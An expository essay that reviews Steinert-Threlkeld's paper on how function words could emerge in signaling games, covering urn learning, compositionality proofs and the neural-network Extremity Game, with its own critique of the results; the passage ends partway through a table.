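# Steinert-Threlkeld's "Toward the Emergence of Nontrivial Compositionality": function words in signaling games

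## Signaling games, function words and the question the paper asks

Shane Steinert-Threlkeld's *Toward the Emergence of Nontrivial Compositionality* (2020) is a short paper about how the distinction between content words and function words could have arisen. Every natural language has content words, such as nouns and verbs, which supply subject matter, and function words, such as "the" and "did", which supply grammatical structure. Steinert-Threlkeld, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a language can have function words only if some of its expressions combine in a way other than simple conjunction. He proves that three assumptions common in earlier models of language evolution together rule out such combination when communication is perfect. He then drops one of the assumptions and describes a game in which two neural networks, with no shared language at the start, learn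 signals, some of which work like function words.

### The Lewis signaling game

Words get their meanings by convention, but people could not have used words to agree on the first conventions. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this puzzle in *Convention* (1969), where he treated communication as one kind of coordination problem. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the simpler example of social dancing, where partners do well if one steps forward while the other steps back. In a signaling game, the players must match an act to a state of the world that only one of them can see.

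The smallest signaling game has two states, two signals and two acts. Nature picks state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. The sender sees the state and sends signal A or signal B. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and performs act 1 or act 2. If the number of the act matches the number of the state, both players win; otherwise both lose. Neither signal means anything at first. Since the players win and lose together, neither has a reason to mislead the other.

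In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) describe the eight ways a single round can go, four of them wins and four losses. A protocol is the system of signal use the two players end up with, and it covers what they do in both states. Three protocols matter here.

| Protocol | In state 1 | In state 2 | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for state 1, B for state 2 | signal A, act 1 | signal B, act 2 | all |
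| B for state 1, A for state 2 | signal B, act 1 | signal A, act 2 | all |
| Pooling | signal A, act 1 | signal A, act 1 | half |

Lewis calls a protocol that never fails a signaling system. This game has exactly two. They differ only in which signal goes with which state, and the rules favour neither. If A comes to mean state 1, that is only because both players treat it that way, which is why the meaning counts as conventional.

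In the pooling protocol, the sender sends A whatever the state, and the receiver performs act 1 whatever the signal, so they win only when the state is 1. The protocol is poor, but it is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the sender began to use B for state 2, the receiver would still perform act 1. If the receiver began to respond to the signal, it would still receive only A.

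Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses a measure from the philosopher Brian Skyrms that puts a number on the difference. The information that a signal $m$ carries about a state $s$ is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s)},$$

the logarithm of how much the signal raises the probability of the state. In a signaling system, A raises the probability of one state from 1/2 to 1, so it carries $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, which is all there is to know. In the pooling protocol A leaves the probability at 1/2 and carries $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

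Good protocols are also rare. If each player must follow one fixed rule, the sender and receiver each have four to choose from, which makes sixteen pairs. Two pairs always win, two always lose, and the other twelve win half the time.

### Learning with urns

Much of the research on signaling games concerns how little intelligence players need to develop a shared code when they cannot confer. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, credit Skyrms with asking for the simplest mechanism that will reliably produce a signaling system. Their candidate is a rule by which a player chooses each option with a probability proportional to the rewards it has brought so far. Psychologists and economists had already used this rule to model learning in animals and people. A player who follows it only has to remember past successes, and does not need to model the other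 player or even know that there is one.

Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms (2020) describe the rule with balls and urns in *On the Evolution of Compositional Language*. The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one A ball and one B ball. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. The sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws one from the urn for the signal received. After a win, both players put back the ball they drew and add another of the same kind. After a loss, they only put the balls back.

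Suppose the state in the first round is 1. The sender draws A from the state-1 urn, with probability 1/2, and the receiver draws act 1 from the A urn, also with probability 1/2. They win. The sender's state-1 urn now holds two A balls and one B ball, so the probability of sending A in state 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The receiver's A urn now holds two balls for act 1 and one for act 2, so the probability of act 1 after A also rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

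This one win does less for overall success than one might expect. In state 1 the players now succeed with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{18} \approx 0.61,$$

up from 0.5. In state 2 they have become worse, because the receiver now leans towards act 1 on hearing A:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 0.42.$$

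The chance of winning, averaged over the two states, has risen slightly, from 0.500 to about 0.514. The direction of further learning has changed more. In state 2, signal A now wins one time in three and signal B one time in two, so the sender will collect B balls in that urn faster than A balls. B has started to acquire a meaning in state 2 because of a chance event in state 1.

Argiento and colleagues proved that this tilt is enough. Write $x_{1A}$ for the share of all the sender's balls that are A balls in the state-1 urn, and so on for the other three kinds, and let

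$$Q = x_{1A}\,x_{2B} - x_{1B}\,x_{2A}.$$

$Q$ is zero when the sender's two urns hold A and B in the same proportion, so the signals carry no information. At the start, all four shares are 1/4 and $Q = 0$. After the winning round above, they are 2/5, 1/5, 1/5 and 1/5, and $Q = 1/25$. The proof shows that once $Q$ is nonzero, the process on average moves it further from zero, so uninformative protocols are unstable and the players do not stay in them. The share of rounds won approaches 100% with probability 1, and the players are equally likely to end up in either of the two signaling systems.

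That guarantee does not hold in larger games. Hu and colleagues studied the same rule with any number of states and signals. They found that the expected payoff still rises on average, but play can settle permanently on a flawed protocol, in which one signal stands for several states while another state has more signals than it needs. One of their examples reaches only 80% of the best possible efficiency. So when learners in a larger game get stuck below perfect success, the cause may be the learning rule rather than what they are trying to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld's networks learn by a more elaborate method that also makes successful choices more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely.

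### Compositionality

The two-state game explains how a signal can acquire a meaning, but it has nothing in it resembling grammar. A and B have no parts, and as Barrett and colleagues note, the language that evolves involves no composition at all. Human languages build sentences out of smaller meaningful pieces, and the standard account of how they do it is the principle of compositionality: the meanings of the parts of a complex expression, together with the way the parts are combined, determine the meaning of the whole. Most current work in semantics presupposes it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004). Written as an equation, in the form that Freeborn gives it, the principle is

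$$I\big(\sigma(m_1, \ldots, m_n)\big) = f\big(I(m_1), \ldots, I(m_n)\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ joins the parts $m_1$ to $m_n$ into one expression, $I$ assigns meanings, and $f$ is whatever operation the language uses to derive the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts.

The meaning of a phrase depends on how its parts are combined as well as on the parts themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example "large horse painting", which can describe a big painting of a horse or a painting of a big horse, depending on what "large" modifies. The same entry gives the main argument for compositionality, which is that people understand sentences they have never met. Any English speaker can work out the meaning of "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television" from the words and their arrangement, without having been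 taught it. Some philosophers doubt that natural languages are fully compositional. Steinert-Threlkeld takes them to be, and gives the same reason, the ability to produce and understand a potentially infinite number of new expressions.

On its own, though, the principle is weak, because it puts hardly any limit on $f$. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a language with no synonyms could assign meanings to its sentences at random and still satisfy the equation, since some function will always match the list. We can therefore call a communication system compositional without knowing how its parts work together. The simplest way is conjunction, as when "red dress" describes a thing that is red and is a dress. Steinert-Threlkeld calls a system trivially compositional if its complex expressions always work like that, and non-trivially compositional if some parts modify others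 in a different way. His argument depends on which of the two a model can produce, because he thinks function words need non-trivial compositionality.

### Content words and function words

The paper opens with the first stanza of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", from *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), which begins:

> Twas brillig, and the slithy toves
> Did gyre and gimble in the wabe

Steinert-Threlkeld points out that this poem, often called nonsense, is only partly so. Its nouns, verbs and adjectives are nonsense, but its determiners, auxiliaries, tenses and conjunctions are ordinary English, and they show how the nonsense words fit together. "The" and the plural ending mark "toves" as a plural noun, so "slithy", which comes between "the" and "toves", has to be an adjective. "Did" marks "gyre" as a verb and puts the event in the past, and "and" marks "gimble" as a second verb. A reader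 who has no idea what a tove is can still say what the toves did and where they did it.

Deleting the function words has the opposite effect. A reader of "dog child garden chase" can tell what the sentence is about, but not who chased whom, when, or whether the chase happened.

Linguists also distinguish content words from function words by how easily new ones can be added. Content words fall into open classes, so a new noun is easy to introduce, while function words fall into closed classes, so a new determiner is very hard to introduce. Steinert-Threlkeld calls what function words contribute "grammatical glue". The term "word" is a little loose here, since a tense or plural ending counts too, and languages differ in how much of their grammar they put inside words. In Kalaallisut, the language of Greenland, the single word *atuartariaqalirpuq* has six meaningful parts and means "he began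 to have to study". The boundary is not perfectly sharp, because many words carry some of both kinds of meaning, but languages everywhere have the division. Children also seem ready to learn it. Freeborn cites a 2016 experiment by Nowak and Baggio in which young children learning an artificial grammar were biased towards tracking patterns of function and content words, while adults used any regularity that stood out.

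Steinert-Threlkeld is surprised that so little work had addressed the origin of a feature so universal and so central to modern linguistics. He asks why human languages evolved the division between content and function words, and how it could have emerged. His complaint is fair as applied to formal models of language evolution. Researchers had been modelling how compositional signals arise since at least the late 1990s, but in the prominent models he examines, every signal supplies content. Such a model can account for "dog" and "run" appearing in the same message, but not for "the" or "did". The complaint would be too strong if applied to linguistics in general, because historical linguists have long traced how single function words develop from content words, as the English future "going to" developed from a verb of motion. However, they begin with languages that already have both kinds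 of word.

In the abstract of *Function Words and Context Variability* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, Steinert-Threlkeld describes the intuition that function words help people communicate with a limited vocabulary when the context keeps changing. For example, "biggest" picks out one object on a table of cups and another in a field of cows, so a speaker who has the word does not need a separate name for each object. This intuition motivates the paper's Extremity Game, a signaling game in which the target is always the object in view with the most or least of some property.

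### Versions and dates

The paper went through several versions under different titles, and later authors cite more than one of them. *Function Words and Context Variability* is a preprint dated 31 October 2018 and revised two weeks later. On 4 November 2018 Steinert-Threlkeld presented the work in a talk, "Functional Vocabulary and Context-Dependence", at the Philosophy of Science Association's symposium *Evolutionary Explanations of Compositional Communication* in Seattle. In the same session, Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms presented their own model of compositional signaling, and Travis LaCroix, who later criticized this line of modelling, proposed a way to measure how compositional a signal is.

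*Paying Attention to Function Words* (2018), a six-page version for computer scientists, followed in December at the Emergent Communication Workshop. It describes the game and the experiment and adds technical details of the networks that the journal paper leaves out. Steinert-Threlkeld refers readers to the longer version for the proof about earlier models.

*Philosophy of Science* had accepted the paper by late December 2019. The accepted manuscript, *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality* (2019), is dated 23 December. The journal changed the title to *Toward the Emergence of Nontrivial Compositionality* and published the paper on 1 December 2020. Cambridge University Press, which now hosts the journal, gives the online date as 1 January 2022, when it put up its own copy. The paper's reference list confirms the earlier date, since it lists an article by Barrett and colleagues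 as "in this issue", and that article is in the December 2020 issue.

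## Why earlier models could produce only trivial compositionality

### Two ways to combine meanings

Steinert-Threlkeld calls a communication system trivially compositional if its users always interpret a complex expression by intersecting the meanings of its parts. "Red dress", for example, stands for whatever is in both the set of red things and the set of dresses. For parts that are true or false, such as alarm calls, intersection amounts to joining them with "and". In non-trivial composition, one part modifies another in some other way. "Not red" is a simple case, because intersecting the set of red things with any other set leaves only red things.

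This use of "trivial" comes from research on primate calls, as do the paper's first two examples. Titi monkeys have two alarm calls, A and B. In experiments with model predators, a raptor in the canopy prompted a series of A calls, and a cat on the ground prompted a series of B calls. A cat in the canopy prompted one A followed by Bs, and a raptor on the ground prompted several As followed by Bs. Philippe Schlenker and colleagues proposed in 2016 that B means something noteworthy is happening, and A means there is a serious alert not on the ground. On their analysis, a sequence is true at a given moment if its first call is true at that moment and the rest of the sequence is true at the next. The sequence ABB then means "serious alert above ground, and then something noteworthy, and then something noteworthy". Each call is a claim of its own, and the sequence conjoins the claims. Mélissa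 Berthet and colleagues argue that Titi calls are not trivially compositional. Steinert-Threlkeld acknowledges the dispute but still uses the analysis to illustrate what a trivially compositional system would look like.

Campbell's monkeys have an eagle call, *hok*, and a general alert, *krak*, and can add the suffix *-oo* to either. Schlenker and colleagues propose that a call with the suffix means there is a disturbance that would justify the plain call but is not strong among disturbances of that kind. Whether a disturbance counts as strong depends on the call, so the suffix has no separate meaning that a listener could conjoin with that of *hok*. A disturbance might be weak for an eagle alert yet stronger than most of those that prompt *krak*.

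The suffix is better treated as an illustration than as an established case. According to Gabrić (2021), in *Differentiation Between Agents and Patients in the Putative Two-Word Stage of Language Evolution*, the only largely undisputed evidence of compositional meaning in wild animals concerns "and" meanings. Steinert-Threlkeld's argument about function words does not depend on the results of the monkey research.

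### Why function words need more than conjunction

Function words structure the content that other words provide and contribute no independent content. In a trivially compositional system, every part contributes independent content, since the meaning of the whole is just what the separate meanings have in common. Such a system therefore has no function words.

This is convincing only to the extent that "grammatical glue" describes function words, and it describes some better than others. It fits "not" well. The past tense is a harder case, although Steinert-Threlkeld lists tenses among the function words. A language could have a marker that stands for the set of all past events, and intersecting that set with the set of barkings would give the past barkings. By his description, this marker would be a content word, even though it would express much of what the English ending "-ed" does.

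Steinert-Threlkeld also uses the adjective "skillful" to show that a language can have non-trivial composition without function words. Suppose that Jakub is a skillful rock climber and also a cook. It does not follow that he is a skillful cook. If "skillful" stood for a set of skillful people, whatever they were skillful at, the inference would be valid, because Jakub would belong to the intersection of that set and the set of cooks. "Skillful" therefore combines with its noun non-trivially, but it is still a content word. A language whose only complex expressions consisted of such an adjective followed by a noun would be non-trivially compositional but have no function words. A model that gets beyond conjunction therefore meets a necessary condition for function words, but we still have to examine its signals to see whether any of them act as function words.

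### Three earlier models

Steinert-Threlkeld examines three prominent models of how compositional communication evolves and finds only conjunction in each.

The first is Martin Nowak and David Krakauer's *The evolution of language* (1999), a mathematical model of natural selection. Speakers communicate about events, each consisting of an object and an action. The model compares a language that has a separate word for every event with one that has a word for each object and a word for each action, which speakers use together to describe an event. With ten objects and ten actions, the first language needs a hundred words and the second needs twenty.

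In the model, as LaCroix (2025) describes it in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, each player uses whole-event words with some probability $p$ and two-word combinations the rest of the time. Only $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a few players who do something else cannot spread through the population. The population evolves towards always using combinations. These work by intersection, with the object word narrowing the possibilities to events with that object and the action word narrowing them to the one event that also has that action. LaCroix points out that the model compares two kinds of language but does not explain how the compositional kind could arise.

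Jeffrey Barrett's model does have players who start without a language. Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, extends the signaling game to four states and two senders. Both senders see the state, and each sends 0 or 1 without knowing what the other has sent. The receiver sees both signals, knows which sender each came from, and must choose the act that matches the state. Since each sender has only two signals for four states, neither can identify the state alone. They can do it together if one divides the states into two pairs and the other divides them into two different pairs. Steinert-Threlkeld suggests picturing the states as a two-by-two grid, with one sender naming the row and the other the column:

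| | Second sender: 0 | Second sender: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First sender: 0 | state 1 | state 2 |
| First sender: 1 | state 3 | state 4 |

If the first sender sends 1, the state is 3 or 4. If the second sends 0, the state is 1 or 3, so only state 3 fits both signals.

In *The Evolution of Coding in Signaling Games*, Barrett (2009) treats the two signals as a single message of length two, so that their order serves as a simple syntax. The players learn with urns, adding a ball after each success. In simulations, about three quarters of the runs approached perfect communication, and the others got stuck at a success rate of about 75%. With eight states and three senders, about a third of runs approached perfect communication, and most did when the players also removed a ball after each failure.

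The third model, from Mordatch and Abbeel's *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (2017), has a much richer setting. Its agents are neural networks in a simulated two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and all the agents share one reward. They communicate with a vocabulary of up to twenty abstract symbols, which have no meaning at the start. Each agent sees the world from its own position and at a random orientation, so the agents have no common directions such as "top left".

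Mordatch and Abbeel rewarded the reuse of common symbols to keep the vocabulary small. The agents came to use separate symbols for the action, the landmark and the agent who should act. A message that the researchers label GOTO, RED, BLUE-AGENT picks out the one goal that involves going, the red landmark and the blue agent. The symbols have no fixed order, and Mordatch and Abbeel say that each contributes to the meaning independently.

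### The limitative result

Steinert-Threlkeld argues that the three models have the same limitation because they share three assumptions:

- A1: The agents communicate about a fixed set of states.
- A2: Communication is optimal when the receiver identifies the true state.
- A3: Every message is a sequence of the same length, and the signals for each position come from a fixed set.

The states are object-action pairs in Nowak and Krakauer's model, points in an abstract space in Barrett's, and combinations of agent, action and landmark in Mordatch and Abbeel's. This last model fits A3 only loosely, since its agents can stay silent and can put their symbols in any order. They also leave out obvious information, so when there is only one landmark, they develop no symbol for it.

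The limitative result is that under these assumptions, optimal communication is trivially compositional. To state it exactly, let $X$ be the set of states and $M_i$ the set of signals available in position $i$ of a message. A sender is a function $f$ from states to messages, and a receiver is a function $g$ from messages back to states:

$$X \xrightarrow{\;f\;} \prod_i M_i \xrightarrow{\;g\;} X.$$

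The product in the middle is the set of all possible sequences with one signal in each position. The function $f$ can represent one sender or several, and the states can have any structure or none. The meaning of the signal $m_i$ in position $i$ is the set of states in which the sender puts that signal in that position:

$$f_i^{-1}(m_i) = \{x \in X : f(x)_i = m_i\}.$$

Communication is perfect if $g(f(x)) = x$ for every state $x$. In that case, for every message $m$ that the sender uses,

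$$\{g(m)\} = \bigcap_i f_i^{-1}(m_i).$$

The left side is the state the receiver chooses, and the right side is the intersection of the meanings of the parts. The proof has three steps.

1. If communication is perfect, the sender never uses one message for two states. Suppose $f(x) = f(y)$. The receiver gives the same answer to the same message, so $g(f(x)) = g(f(y))$. Since the receiver is always right, the left side is $x$ and the right side is $y$, and $x = y$. Mathematicians call a function with this property injective.
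2. Take a message $m$ that the sender uses in state $x$. A state belongs to the intersection if the sender's message for it has the same signal as $m$ in the first position, the same signal in the second, and so on through every position. The message for that state is then $m$ itself.
3. By the first step, $x$ is the only state for which the sender uses $m$. The intersection therefore contains $x$ and nothing else, and $x$ is the state that the receiver chooses.

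### How much the result shows

The proof is correct, but much of its conclusion follows from how it defines the meaning of a part. The intersection on the right side of the formula is the set of states in which the sender uses every part of a message, and therefore the whole message. This is true of any code, however arbitrary. Perfect communication only ensures that the set has one member.

An example with four states makes the problem visible. Suppose that a dog or a cat is either running or sleeping, and compare two codes:

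| State | Orderly code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| dog runs | 00 | 00 |
| dog sleeps | 01 | 01 |
| cat runs | 10 | 11 |
| cat sleeps | 11 | 10 |

In the orderly code, the first signal names the animal and the second names the activity. In the scrambled code, the first signal still names the animal, but the second is 1 when the dog sleeps or the cat runs, so it does not name an activity. The formula still holds. For the message 11, the first signal gives {cat runs, cat sleeps}, the second gives {dog sleeps, cat runs}, and only "cat runs" is in both sets.

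The scrambled code can also be described, arguably more naturally, as one in which the first signal determines how to read the second. The second signal is about the activity, but 1 means "sleeps" after the signal for the dog and "runs" after the signal for the cat. On this description one part modifies the other, as non-trivial composition requires. Both descriptions fit the same messages and states. The limitative result guarantees that every perfect code has an intersective description, but it does not show that the agents interpret the parts that way, and trivial compositionality is defined in terms of interpretation.

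Scrambled codes are also common. There are 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four states, and all of them allow perfect communication. Only eight use one signal for the animal and the other for the activity. In the other sixteen, one of the signals has a mixed meaning like the one above. Barrett's states have no animals or activities in them, so any of the 24 codes can be drawn as a neat grid after the players settle on it. Barrett makes a similar point with an invented language for eight states, in which "blue" covers states 1, 2, 5 and 8. Its speakers think colour is a real division in the world, but it is only a convention that happens to work.

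Whether agents interpret the parts separately depends on how they are built. Barrett's receiver has four urns, one for each pair of signals, and none for a single signal. What it learns from the pair 00 does not affect its response to 01, so it treats each pair as one signal. LaCroix quotes the linguist Michael Franke, who says of such models that we can describe the meaning of a complex signal as a function of its parts, but "there is no justification for doing so". LaCroix argues that the signals are compositional for the senders but not for the receiver, and Freeborn agrees.

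The evidence is better for Mordatch and Abbeel's agents. An agent that receives GOTO immediately moves towards the middle of the landmarks, then turns towards a particular one when the colour symbol arrives. It is clearly responding to the first symbol before it has the whole message.

The definition of meaning can even make *-oo* look trivial. Suppose that Campbell's monkeys had only four things to report: a strong or weak eagle disturbance, and a strong or weak disturbance of another kind. They use *hok* and *krak* for the strong ones and add *-oo* for the weak ones. If the absence of a suffix counts as a signal, every message has two positions, and the proof applies. Under this definition, the meaning of *-oo* is the set of both weak disturbances, the meaning of *hok* is the set of both eagle disturbances, and their intersection is the weak eagle disturbance. Because there are so few states,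 the uses of the suffix can be listed, and it no longer has to be understood relative to the call.

The result as Steinert-Threlkeld words it also has a gap, because the proof assumes that the sender always uses the same message in the same state, which does not follow from A1 to A3. Suppose there are two states and a sender who sends two signals, each A or B. In state 1 the sender tosses a coin to choose between AA and BB, and in state 2 between AB and BA. A receiver who checks whether the signals match will always be right. But each signal, in each position, occurs in both states, so intersecting the meanings of the parts never rules out either state. This code satisfies all three assumptions but is not intersective.

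Steinert-Threlkeld considers players who act probabilistically and replies in a note that A2 makes optimal players effectively deterministic. This is true of the receiver, but a sender with more messages than states can choose randomly between synonyms without doing any worse. He does say that a version of the result for probabilistic behaviour would be worth pursuing. The gap does not affect his conclusion about Barrett's game, where perfect communication needs all four messages, so there are no synonyms.

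### Which assumption to drop

Steinert-Threlkeld takes the result to show that a model meant to produce non-trivial composition must give up at least one of the assumptions. Two earlier approaches dropped A3. In his own negation game, a sender can put an extra signal in front of another, and in the hierarchical games of Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms, either of two senders can stay silent. Because messages in these games vary in length, the set of possible messages is not a product of the kind the proof requires.

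This way out works only if silence doesn't count as a signal. If it does, shorter messages can be padded with blanks to equal length, as in the *-oo* example, and the proof applies again to a perfect code in the negation game. Steinert-Threlkeld is not quite consistent about this, since he places Mordatch and Abbeel's model under A3 although its agents can also be silent.

His new model, the Extremity Game, keeps A2 and A3 and drops A1. The receiver still has to identify the right object and every message still has two parts, but the set of objects in view changes between rounds.

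## The Extremity Game and what the neural networks learned

### The rules of the game

In the Extremity Game, a sender and a receiver look at the same objects, and the sender has to get the receiver to pick a particular one. The objects differ in gradable properties (those that come in degrees), such as size and lightness. Steinert-Threlkeld gives each property a scale, which is an ordered set of degrees. For the size of a circle, the degrees are the possible lengths of its radius.

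The objects in view make up the context. Not every set of objects qualifies, because each object must have either the highest or the lowest degree in the set on at least one scale. The four circles below form a context, with size and lightness measured from 1 to 9:

| Circle | Size | Lightness | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 9 | 4 | largest |
| X | 1 | 6 | smallest |
| Y | 4 | 1 | darkest |
| Z | 6 | 9 | lightest |

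A round has four steps.

1. Nature chooses a context and a target in it, for example these four circles and X.
2. The sender sees the context and the target, and sends a message.
3. The receiver sees the context and the message, but not which object is the target, and picks an object.
4. If the receiver picks X, both players get the same reward. Otherwise neither gets anything.

A message consists of a dimension signal followed by a polarity signal. The set of dimension signals, $M_S$, has one signal for each property, and the set of polarity signals, $M_P$, always has two. With two properties, the sender can choose A or B and then 0 or 1, which makes four messages for four circles. The names of the sets describe the roles Steinert-Threlkeld has in mind, but the rules give the signals no meaning, so A need not stand for a property.

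The context changes from round to round, so the same circle can be extreme in different ways. Z is the lightest circle above, but it would be the largest among smaller and lighter circles. In the experiment, each property takes about twenty values, so two properties allow about 400 different circles. A sender with four messages cannot have a separate message for each circle, so it needs messages that work like "the biggest".

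### A small grammar of superlatives

Steinert-Threlkeld based the two sets of signals on a simplified semantics for superlatives. In this semantics, an adjective does not stand for a set of objects. It stands for a function that takes an object and returns its degree, so "size" returns 9 for W and 1 for X. The ending "-est" takes such a function, $P$, and picks out the object in the context $c$ that has the highest degree:

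$$[\![\text{-est}]\!]^c(P)(x) \text{ is true if and only if } x \in c \text{ and } P(x) \geq P(x') \text{ for every } x' \in c.$$

"Least" works the same way with the lowest degree. In the context above, "size" with "-est" picks out W, and "size" with "least" picks out X.

"-est" operates on the meaning of the adjective instead of adding a second description, so combining it with "size" is not conjunction. Every circle has some size, so "size" alone rules nothing out and gives no set of objects to intersect with another. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, likewise use "biggest apple" as an example of a phrase whose meaning is more than an intersection.

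The experiment tests whether the players learn to use A and B like adjectives, and 0 and 1 like "least" and "-est". If they did, their four messages would pick out every circle in every context.

### The networks and their training

Both players are neural networks, which use many adjustable weights to turn lists of numbers into other numbers. Steinert-Threlkeld gives the details in the workshop version of the paper. For $n$ properties, a context has $2n$ objects, and each object is a list of $n$ numbers. The sender takes in $2n^2$ numbers, which is 8 for two properties and 18 for three. The target always comes first in the sender's list, but the receiver gets the objects in random order, so the players cannot succeed by communicating the target's position.

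The sender passes its numbers through two layers of 64 units. It then produces two sets of probabilities, one for the dimension signals and one for the polarity signals, and draws a signal from each.

The Basic Receiver takes in all the properties of all the objects together with both signals. It passes them through three layers, produces a probability for each object, and samples one using these probabilities.

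The Attentional Receiver works in two stages. The first stage takes in the objects and the dimension signal, but not the polarity signal, and chooses one property. The second stage takes in the polarity signal and each object's degree on the chosen property, and picks an object. Suppose the target is X and the first stage chooses size. The second stage then receives the sizes 9, 1, 4 and 6, in some order, but not the objects' lightness. If the polarity signal has come to mean "lowest", this stage picks the circle of size 1. Steinert-Threlkeld defends this design by citing research on human vision, in which attention responds to salient differences in dimensions such as colour and shade.

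The networks learn through an algorithm called REINFORCE, which adjusts the weights after each batch of 64 games to make successful choices more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely. The urns described earlier work on the same principle, but a network uses the same weights for every context, so what it learns in one context also affects its choices in others. A separate urn for every context would be impractical, because even two properties allow billions of contexts.

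Steinert-Threlkeld trained the networks on one, two and three properties, for 5,000, 20,000 and 50,000 batches respectively. The longest run was 3.2 million games. He ran ten trials for each number of properties with each receiver, then tested every trained pair on 5,000 new games.

### How often they succeeded

The table gives the average share of test games won over the ten trials, with the standard deviation in brackets.

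| Properties | Objects | Chance | Basic Receiver | Attentional Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.975 (0.006) | 0.959 (0.005) |
| 2 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.985 (0.003) | 0.964 (0.005) |
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.731 (0.062) | 0.697 (0.144) |

With one or two properties, both receivers reliably learned to communicate. With three, both did far better than chance but usually got stuck with a flawed protocol. The Attentional Receiver's results also varied widely, with many trials ending near 88% and others doing very badly. Four trials at 88% and six at about 58%, for example, would fit its average and spread.

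Attention changed the players' code but did not make them more successful. With one and two properties, the Basic Receiver did slightly better, by margins well above the variation between trials. With three properties, the difference between the averages is too small relative to the variation to show which receiver did better.

### Two different codes

A perfect code for two properties needs one message for each of four kinds of target: the smallest, largest, darkest and lightest object. Here are two such codes:

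| Target | Superlative code | Maximally separating code |
|---|---|---|
| smallest | A0 | A0 |
| largest | A1 | B1 |
| darkest | B0 | B0 |
| lightest | B1 | A1 |

The superlative code follows the grammar above: A means size, B means lightness, 0 means lowest and 1 means highest. Steinert-Threlkeld found this kind of code in successful games with the Attentional Receiver. He charts how often the sender used each signal for each property and each polarity in individual trials. In these examples, the dimension signals reliably track the property on which the target is extreme, and the polarity signals track whether it is highest or lowest. He does not report how many trials produced this code.

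With the Basic Receiver and two or three properties, the players always developed what Steinert-Threlkeld calls a "maximally" separating code, in which the messages for the two ends of a property have no signal in common. In the example, the message for the smallest object is A0 and the message for the largest is B1. A now covers the smallest and the lightest objects, so it does not name a property. Steinert-Threlkeld concludes that these players do not treat either signal as a function word.

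The two-property case is closer to the superlative code than this suggests. In the example, 0 always means lowest and 1 always means highest, and every perfect, maximally separating code for two properties has one signal that works this way. The smallest and largest objects get two messages with no signal in common, such as A0 and B1. The other two messages, B0 and A1, each share one signal with A0 and the other with B1. So whichever of these the darkest object gets, it shares one signal with the smallest object's message, and the lightest object's message shares the signal in the same position with the largest object's. The signal in that position gives the polarity. But the code lacks a content word for the polarity signal to modify, because A and B identify a property only in combination with 0 or 1.

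Steinert-Threlkeld tentatively explains the Basic Receiver's preference by the distances between objects. When the four circles are plotted by size and lightness, W and X are about 8.2 units apart, as are Y and Z, while every other pair is about 5.8 units apart. Objects at opposite ends of the same scale are usually the farthest apart, so the sender may be using the most different messages for the most different targets. He did not test this explanation, but the pattern would be very unlikely by chance. Only 8 of the 24 possible codes for two properties are maximally separating, so if the networks settled on codes at random, all ten trials would produce maximally separating codes about once in 59,000 attempts.

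The Attentional Receiver's code follows more directly from its design. The first stage selects a property without the polarity signal, which only the second stage receives. Under the maximally separating code in the table, A could mean that the target was either the smallest object or the lightest, so the first stage would have no way to choose between size and lightness. The second stage receives a list of degrees that doesn't identify the property they belong to, so 0 has to mean the same thing for size as for lightness.

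Only 4 of the 24 codes let this receiver win every round if each message must work the same way in every context. All four are the superlative code with the signals relabelled. Steinert-Threlkeld does not draw this conclusion, but it affects what the experiment can show, because the design had already determined what kind of code the networks would have if they succeeded. They still had to discover which signal would stand for which property and polarity, and in the three-property game they often failed.

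### Whether the code is non-trivial

Steinert-Threlkeld argues that the polarity signals in the superlative code can be interpreted as function words. The dimension signals supply content, and the polarity signals modify it by indicating which end of the scale the target is on. Freeborn accepts this description and says that the polarity signal does not contribute "a second, independent proposition". Carcassi (2026), in *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics*, also says that items in the model combine by function application, where the meaning of one item is a function that takes the meaning of the other as its input.

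However, the code also has an intersective reading, which the paper does not consider. Let A mean "extreme in size" and let 0 mean "lowest on some property". In the first context, A applies to W and X, and 0 applies to X and Y. Only X is in both sets, so A0 picks out the smallest circle by conjunction.

This works for every message in every context of the experiment, provided there are no ties. With $n$ properties, there are $2n$ ways to be extreme and $2n$ objects. Every object must be extreme in at least one way, so each is extreme in exactly one. The largest circle cannot also be the darkest, so it cannot belong to both "extreme in size" and "lowest on some property".

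The limitative result guarantees such a reading within any single context, where the set of objects is fixed. Varying the context avoids the result only if no single set of intersective meanings works across all the contexts, but one does here.

To separate the two readings, we need a context that the original game does not allow:

| Circle | Size | Lightness | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | 1 | largest and darkest |
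| L | 1 | 5 | smallest |
| M | 5 | 9 | lightest |
| N | 4 | 4 | none |

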